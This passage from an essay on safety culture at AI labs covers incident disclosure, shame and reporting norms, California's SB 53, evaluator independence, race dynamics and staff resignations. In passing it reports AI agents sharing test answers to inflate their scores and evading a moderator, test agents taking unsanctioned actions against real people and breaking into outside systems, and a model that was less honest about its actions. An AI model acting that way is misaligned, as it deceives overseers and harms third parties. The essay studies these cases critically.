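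Agents that share answers can inflate their own scores, and a safety team would want to know that they had tried to evade a moderator. No public evidence shows that OpenAI published a score it knew the wiki had inflated. The known fault is the delay in disclosure. OpenAI had a point that no standard set a deadline, but without one a company can wait until outsiders find the problem. By the following week, volunteers were finding more sites that agents had used.

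The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was much quicker to report an accident of its own. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents under test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. By 5 August, eight days after the security team noticed the data, Willison (2026) was quoting the institute's technical report. AISI found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges. None of the attacks succeeded, and AISI knew of no harm.

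AISI's staff also wrote about their own part in the accident. According to Out-Law, a law firm's news service, they listed five possible contributing factors. They had switched off some of the models' safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access without telling them what they were not allowed to do there.

AISI showed that an organisation can investigate an incident and publish a detailed account, including its own mistakes, in little more than a week. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because AISI has no customers or share price to protect, and the people its agents had targeted might have noticed anyway.

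### Would shame drive mistakes underground?

The main objection to stigmatizing safety shortcuts is that frightened people hide things, as Bosk warned about shaming individuals in medicine. If an engineer hides a scoring error in a published system card for fear of disgrace, customers are worse off than if nobody had felt ashamed.

Airlines had this problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks before and narrowly survived. They told their own company, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a programme to collect reports of such incidents. Pilots had reason to hesitate before confessing to the FAA, which can fine them or suspend their licences, so from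 1976 NASA received the reports instead and removed the names.

The FAA also agreed not to fine or suspend pilots for violations they reported within ten days. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and a pilot loses it if the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years. Pilots and other aviation staff have since sent in more than a million reports. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but better aircraft and training also contributed, so we can't tell from the accident record how much the reports helped. The number of reports does show that many people will report their own errors when they run little risk of punishment for it.

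Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, found something similar in hospitals. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she examined drug errors in eight units of two hospitals and expected the best-led teams to have the fewest. Instead, units with better leadership and closer working relationships had higher recorded error rates. Edmondson suspected that their nurses were more willing to talk about errors. A research assistant who did not know the error rates then observed the units and ranked them by how open they seemed, and the ranking closely matched the rates.

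Eight units is a very small sample, and some of the well-led ones may have made more errors. But if Edmondson was right, counting admitted mistakes is a poor way to choose whom to shame. A lab that reports 30 problems in its system card may have searched much harder than a lab that reports none.

Researchers who retract a paper lose standing, though apparently not if they report the error themselves. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) compared the earlier work of authors who had retracted a paper with similar papers by other people. After a retraction, citations to each earlier paper fell by an average of 6.9 per cent a year relative to the comparison papers. There was no such loss when the authors had reported the error themselves.

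Authors weren't randomly assigned to confess, so confession may not be the whole explanation. People who report their own errors have usually made honest mistakes, whereas many of the other retractions involved fraud, which gives readers good reason to distrust the author's earlier papers. Either way, scientists evidently can tell the two groups apart, and a retraction alone did not stop them from citing a colleague.

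### Shaming that lets people back in

The criminologist John Braithwaite drew a similar distinction in *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989). In what he called reintegrative shaming, people condemn an act but continue to respect the person who did it, and eventually make clear that the matter is over. In stigmatizing shaming, they treat the act as proof of what the person is and never stop condemning them. Braithwaite argued that stigmatizing shaming often increases offending, because outcasts seek the company of others who approve of what they did.

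He and Toni Makkai later tested the idea on inspectors of Australian nursing homes. Homes visited by inspectors who combined disapproval with respect tended to comply better afterwards, while those visited by stigmatizing inspectors tended to get worse. Inspectors who overlooked breaches did not get good results either. The inspectors differed in other ways that might have affected the results, but the study is more relevant to AI labs than research on street crime because it concerns organisations under safety rules.

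Braithwaite warned against the kind of stigma discussed here, which is a problem for anyone who wants safety shortcuts to end careers. One answer is to reserve that stigma for a narrow class of acts and accept people back after other misconduct. Epoch was accepted back in this way after FrontierMath. Critics were harsh, Epoch's leaders admitted the mistake, and researchers kept using their work. METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic relied partly on a version of an index that Epoch had designed.

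### Making concealment the disgrace

The profession should reserve disgrace for concealment. People who make a mistake, or even take a shortcut under pressure, should be able to recover by reporting it promptly. The field should stop trusting anyone who knowingly hides that a published safety result is misleading.

The reason is partly arithmetical. Suppose an engineer discovers an error and cares only about personal standing. Reporting it costs D for certain, while hiding it costs H if others find out, which happens with probability p. The engineer reports the error only if

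D < pH

Suppose colleagues treat a confessed error as harshly as a hidden one that is discovered, so that the penalties for each, D and H, are both 100 (the numbers are invented). An engineer then does better by hiding the error whenever the chance of discovery, p, is below 100 per cent. If colleagues cut D to 5 and leave H at 100, reporting is better once p exceeds 5 per cent. Doubling both penalties would not change this threshold, because it depends only on the ratio of D to H. Many engineers would report an error out of conscience, but a good rule should not depend on that.

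Under this rule, colleagues would have no reason to disgrace AISI's testers. The same goes for a more serious lapse at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, for eleven months, the company did not run filters against biological weapons on conversations with its contractors. Anthropic revealed this in its own August report. As the headline shows, a lab can expect little credit from the press for confessing, but Mowshowitz, a commentator who often criticizes labs, thanked the company in *Anthropic Risk Report* for sharing alarming information that it "did not have to disclose". People inside the industry need to react more like Mowshowitz if they want more admissions.

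Labs could abuse this leniency by taking risks on purpose and then confessing. The FAA excludes deliberate and repeated violations from its leniency, which is a sensible model. Under a similar rule, a lab that knowingly skipped a test would still face a penalty, though a smaller one than if it had hidden the omission. The rule also needs a deadline, or labs could excuse any late disclosure by saying they were investigating thoroughly. Ten days was enough for pilots, and AISI published in eight days.

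Establishing what someone knew is harder. Labs could make this easier by depositing a dated test plan with an outside body before testing starts, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. A difference between the plan and the system card would not prove bad faith, but somebody would have to explain it. Evaluators can also ask direct questions, because a false answer is much harder to pass off as an oversight than a gap in a long report. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its results on GPT-5 were not misleading.

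### What California's law forbids

California already has a similar law. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, forbids developers of the largest AI models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest error in a system card should not violate it.

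Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and is at most $1 million per violation. The maximum fine for a violation is therefore less than 0.2 per cent of any covered developer's annual revenue. This is a weak financial deterrent, though a public finding that a lab had lied about a catastrophic risk could do it far more harm by driving away customers and recruits. That finding would be against the company, and colleagues would still need to know who had approved the statement.

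The poorly disclosed cases would be hard to prosecute. FrontierMath did not measure catastrophic risk, and Anthropic could defend "not yet by a factor of 2" as a reasonable reading of an uncertain estimate. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a model deceiving its developer counts only if its behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Agents that swap test answers on a wiki might well not meet that threshold.

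The law is more useful on redactions. A developer may remove trade secrets from the documents it has to publish, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secrets, and keep the full version for five years. An engineer tempted to hide a bad result by redacting it would know that an investigator might later read the original.

### Evaluators who need the lab's permission

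Independent evaluators are working out similar rules, and their terms changed during 2026. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers expected different terms in future. By the November assessment, Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether the missing evidence mattered to the findings.

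That last right is a good minimum standard because it makes hidden omissions visible. It does not make an evaluator independent in the way that the PCAOB is independent of audit firms, since METR still needs an invitation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment for the assessment, but acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had received and turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

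## Rushed deployment

Rushed deployment is harder to stigmatize than benchmark gaming or evaluation tampering because a lab can rush a release without lying to anyone. It can say openly that it tested a model for one week, and engineers who would despise a faked score may just think the company moves fast.

Executives choose the release date, and they answer to investors and customers, who reward them for launching before a rival. There is also no agreed standard for when a release is too early. A week of testing may be plenty for a small update but far too little for a new kind of agent. Most early releases do no visible harm, so people who objected tend to look foolish afterwards.

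### The night before Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was for freezing weather, and they feared the cold would stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the boosters' joints. NASA's managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Lund then supported the launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the company's approval, so his superior signed it. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

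Lund had a strong professional identity to draw on, but his colleague asked him to set it aside for one decision. In Akerlof and Kranton's terms, he could measure himself against two ideals, the engineer's and the manager's, and the manager's ideal was to keep an important customer happy.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used this case to develop the idea of normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers had found damaged O-rings after several earlier flights. They recorded the damage, reviewed it under NASA's formal procedures and judged the risk acceptable. Each safe return made the next approval easier. Engineers had once had to show that a launch was safe, but that night in January 1986 they had to show that it was unsafe, and they lacked the data.

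A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Before the accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. The chance of such a record was 79 per cent (0.99²⁴) if the engineers were right and almost 100 per cent if the managers were, so it was hardly a reason to prefer the managers' figure. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. An AI lab that has released 24 models early without a disaster has about as little evidence that releasing early is safe.

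### Drifting while following every rule

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that frontier labs are vulnerable to the same drift. It takes four mechanisms from research on organisational failure and looks for each in past disasters and in AI development.

| Mechanism | Earlier disaster | AI labs, according to Barkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
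| Pressure to produce | NASA had already postponed the launch several times | Labs compete with one another, and the United States competes with China |
| False assurance from past success | Shuttles kept returning safely with damaged O-rings | People treat a release without an accident as proof that the tests were good enough |
| Structural secrecy | At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, warnings did not reach people who could act on them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach those who decide on a release |
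| Weakening of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX for the regulator | Labs write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies |

Their most important claim is that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster. Suppose a lab requires a test plan and a formal review for every release. It tests its first model for three weeks, and nothing goes wrong after the launch. It then plans two weeks of testing for the second model and eight days for the third. Reviewers approve each plan, and staff finish every test in it. None of these releases counts as rushed deployment as defined here, because the lab always kept to its plan. But the lab now does less than half as much testing on models that are probably more capable.

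This makes shame harder to rely on. Vaughan thought NASA's managers sincerely believed the launch was safe, and she rejected the idea that they had knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives. Colleagues can readily condemn someone who hides a failed test, but in a case of drift they may find only reasonable people who each approved a small change. They may also have approved some of the changes themselves.

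Barkett and colleagues concede that they have no proof that drift is happening at AI labs. They chose their cases because investigators had documented each disaster thoroughly, so the cases can't show how often organisations with the same weaknesses avoid disaster. AI labs also employ many people who study these dangers, more so than NASA and Boeing did. And a lab may relax a rule because it has learned that the rule was pointless.

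They suggest distinguishing learning from drift by examining how a lab revises its safety policies over several years. If the lab is learning, its revisions should follow new information about safety, whereas if it is drifting, they should follow competitors' moves and become steadily more permissive. They also recommend that a lab answer safety objections in writing and treat stopping as the default, which would restore the burden of proof that NASA lost by requiring staff to produce evidence of safety before each stage of a release.

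### A race between two players

Fear of a competitor is the usual excuse for rushing. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave under that pressure. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the decisions of 338 of them. Each person played a company developing a technology and competed with one other player.

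In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in that round, 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

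Choosing Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything a player had earned. Only players who won or tied could suffer it, and its probability rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. The probability reached a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for someone who always chose Unsafe. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent, these rules imply the following average earnings if each player sticks to one choice throughout.

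| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player always Safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Player always Unsafe** | 48.6 | 27.2 |

A player does better by staying safe when its rival is safe, but when the rival is unsafe, the player earns five times as much by being unsafe as by staying safe.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but found practically no difference. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not. They added the 10 per cent group later, and the paper is inconsistent about whether people in that group chose Unsafe more or less often than the others.

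Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had just done so. For players who had chosen Safe in the previous round and were in an average position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if their rival had just chosen it. Odds 1.9 times as high correspond to a chance of about 65 per cent instead of 50.

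This finding needs confirmation, because the researchers looked for it after their predictions had failed. In the type of statistical model they had registered in advance, the effect narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.057). They also warn that the figures do not show that one player's move caused the other's, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

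The claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, has weaker support, because whether a player's position had a significant effect depended on which other factors the statistical model included. The rules could also explain these choices without assuming that players acted out of fear. The loser could not suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could collect the higher payments for Unsafe at no risk. A lab in second place lacks this protection, because its model can also cause an accident.

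### A norm in only one firm

If the pattern is real, a norm against rushing is fragile when only one firm holds it. If engineers at one lab insist on finishing every test while a rival releases its models early, the first lab is in the top right corner of the table, and its managers can point to the customers it loses each quarter. Its engineers may still believe in the norm, but in Bicchieri's account most people follow a norm only while they expect enough others to follow it.

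Players in the experiment were also more likely to switch to Safe when their rival had just been safe, which is somewhat encouraging. But they could see exactly what the rival had done, whereas an engineer at one lab rarely knows whether another lab finished its tests and may assume it didn't. Labs could reduce this suspicion by publishing their test plans in advance and later reporting which tests they completed.

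The experiment cannot show whether shame would have restrained the players, because they had no colleagues to face and their unsafe choices exposed nobody else to an accident. AI engineers at competing firms may know one another and belong to the same occupation, so a norm across several firms is at least possible.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine its latest models, compared with months for earlier ones. Some testers of a model called o3 had less than a week. Testers of GPT-4, released two years earlier, had six months, and one said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. It released o3 within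 a week of the report.

Automated tests can save time, so the shorter schedule does not prove OpenAI skipped anything. But the testers' complaints had no visible effect on the release date. OpenAI also revised its safety policy that month to say it might adjust its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

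Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. According to the Chinese business news site Huxiu, in *Anthropic研究员辞职，警告AI竞赛正“拿全人类的命下注”* (2026), the company's 2023 policy had promised to pause training if the risks became too high. Under the new version, Anthropic would delay development only if it was in the lead and the risk of catastrophe was significant. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that the company was responding to competition and needed flexibility to remain viable.

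A serious argument for Anthropic's change is that if a lab in second place stops, the leader carries on, and the world may be no safer. But if every lab adopted this rule, it would bind at most one of them, since only one can be in the lead at a time. A lab unsure of its position could easily persuade itself that it was behind. Kaplan explained the change by citing competition rather than new evidence about safety, which points to drift by the test Barkett and colleagues propose, though one revision is too little to establish a pattern.

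### A resignation and its replies

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced he had resigned from Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote on X. He said many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". He asked researchers at the labs whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

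Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two senior colleagues at Anthropic publicly supported parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads research on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that the company had no plan yet for controlling AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that employees in more senior positions were more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI.

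Neither company replied immediately, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

Senior staff expressed their fears under their own names, and neither Hubinger nor Marks treated Coxon as a troublemaker, a label given to earlier objectors in AI and engineering. Hidden disapproval, which keeps many bad norms alive, is therefore not the main obstacle here. But agreeing that the race is dangerous did not commit anyone to leaving it.

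Coxon also did not accuse anyone of a particular shortcut. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His resignation is good evidence of that pressure, but it gives colleagues no rushed release to condemn or person to blame for one.

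Others tried to shame everyone who stayed. In the blog post *Good people refuse to do bad things*, software engineer Antonin (2026) asks staff at the labs "why are you still working for them?" and rejects the usual answers, including that someone worse would take the job. Link and Phelan argue that stigma depends on power, so the post's effect may depend on whether the blogger controls any jobs.

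Persuading the most worried people to resign could also weaken the norm inside a lab. If 30 of 100 engineers object to rushed releases and 20 of those objectors leave, the share of objectors falls from 30 per cent to 12.5, and a newcomer hears far fewer complaints. But a resignation can alert people outside the company. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

### The model that OpenAI held back

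Researchers' objections clearly affected one decision. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was more capable than its predecessor, but it was less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

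These researchers had an advantage over people who object to the race in general, because they could compare two models on the same tests and show that the new one had got worse. It is hard to know how much their disapproval mattered by itself, because OpenAI was under unusual pressure that week. It had just paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

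The delay was also fairly short. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement. A lab can more easily give up a model when it expects a better one soon.

Specialists quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision but disliked how much depended on the company. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how OpenAI made the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it "peculiar that we even debate this", since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Unlike carmakers, which must meet legal standards for brakes, OpenAI set its own standard and measured its own model against it.

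A lab that holds back a release can still use the model internally, where customers cannot see it. Alan Chan of the research institute GovAI told reporters that models inside labs often had not gone through much safety testing and ran without safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought this might have contributed to recent incidents but did not name one. OpenAI has said that it intentionally left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic has said that its models were running without the monitoring used on public versions when they broke into three companies' systems.

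Switching off safeguards can be legitimate, because testers need to know what a model can do without them. The fault may be in failing to contain the test. Still, an engineer who wants to object to premature internal use has no launch date to point to, and may be one of the few people who know about that use.

### From condemning a company to agreeing limits

In November 2026 critics tried to disgrace a whole company. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warned against. The organisers cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, according to the centre's newsletter.

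Anthropic was preparing to go public, so a damaged reputation could have been expensive. But the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and it is very unlikely that all of them wanted Anthropic to slow down. Stigma works best when the people condemning an act agree on why it was wrong. The statement also singled out one company, which might just send customers and recruits to another lab in the same race.

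On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that all labs agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to set the limit. Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's own figures and offering to work together, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

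An agreed limit would give engineers a way to tell an early release from one that is too early, which they now lack. It would also change how they expect rivals to behave, and those expectations seem to matter more than their private opinions. Kaplan's objection is serious, though, because labs that already game benchmarks to look better could game this one to look weaker. The 1978 ruling against an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding also makes a private agreement to hold back products legally risky in the United States, so the labs would probably need Congress to authorise or impose the limit.

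Until then, a lab's own published test plan is the clearest available standard. Engineers who disagree about how much testing is enough can still agree that a lab should not secretly skip tests it promised. A lab might respond by promising very little, but customers and rivals could see that.

### What protects someone who refuses

After Allan McDonald told the *Challenger* commission about the argument over the launch, Thiokol demoted him. The company reinstated him after members of Congress threatened its NASA contracts, and he went on to lead the redesign of the booster joints. Few objectors can count on that kind of help, so their protection depends mostly on the law, their finances and how badly employers need them.

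SB 53, the California law on frontier models, protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through catastrophic risk. An employer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to silence them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who reports through it monthly updates on the company's response.

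An engineer who merely thinks a model needs two more weeks of testing would often fall outside these provisions. Releasing a model early is usually legal, and few early releases would clearly meet the law's high threshold for catastrophic risk. The provisions also do not cover posts on social media, where Coxon made his case.

The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. The AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of the act itself. A person may go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if there is an imminent danger to the public interest. The directive also forbids blacklisting by informal agreement within an industry, which one of the BART engineers said had happened to him. It still covers only reports about breaches of the law, and it probably does little for an engineer employed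 in San Francisco.

Shares can make refusal very expensive. Anthropic employees must stay for six months before they own any of their shares, Mills reports, and Coxon left after four. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation, although he still held shares in OpenAI. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox revealed them, and Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares. A lab that wanted to hear objections could let staff who resigned over a documented safety concern keep some of their unvested shares.

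Scarce skills give some engineers more bargaining power than any of these rules do. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Each of them risked little, because Microsoft had offered them jobs and they knew that nearly all their colleagues had made the same threat. They were also protecting the value of their own shares, whereas threatening to leave over a rushed release would put that value at risk. Engineers may also lose this bargaining power if labs can hand an objector's work to AI agents.
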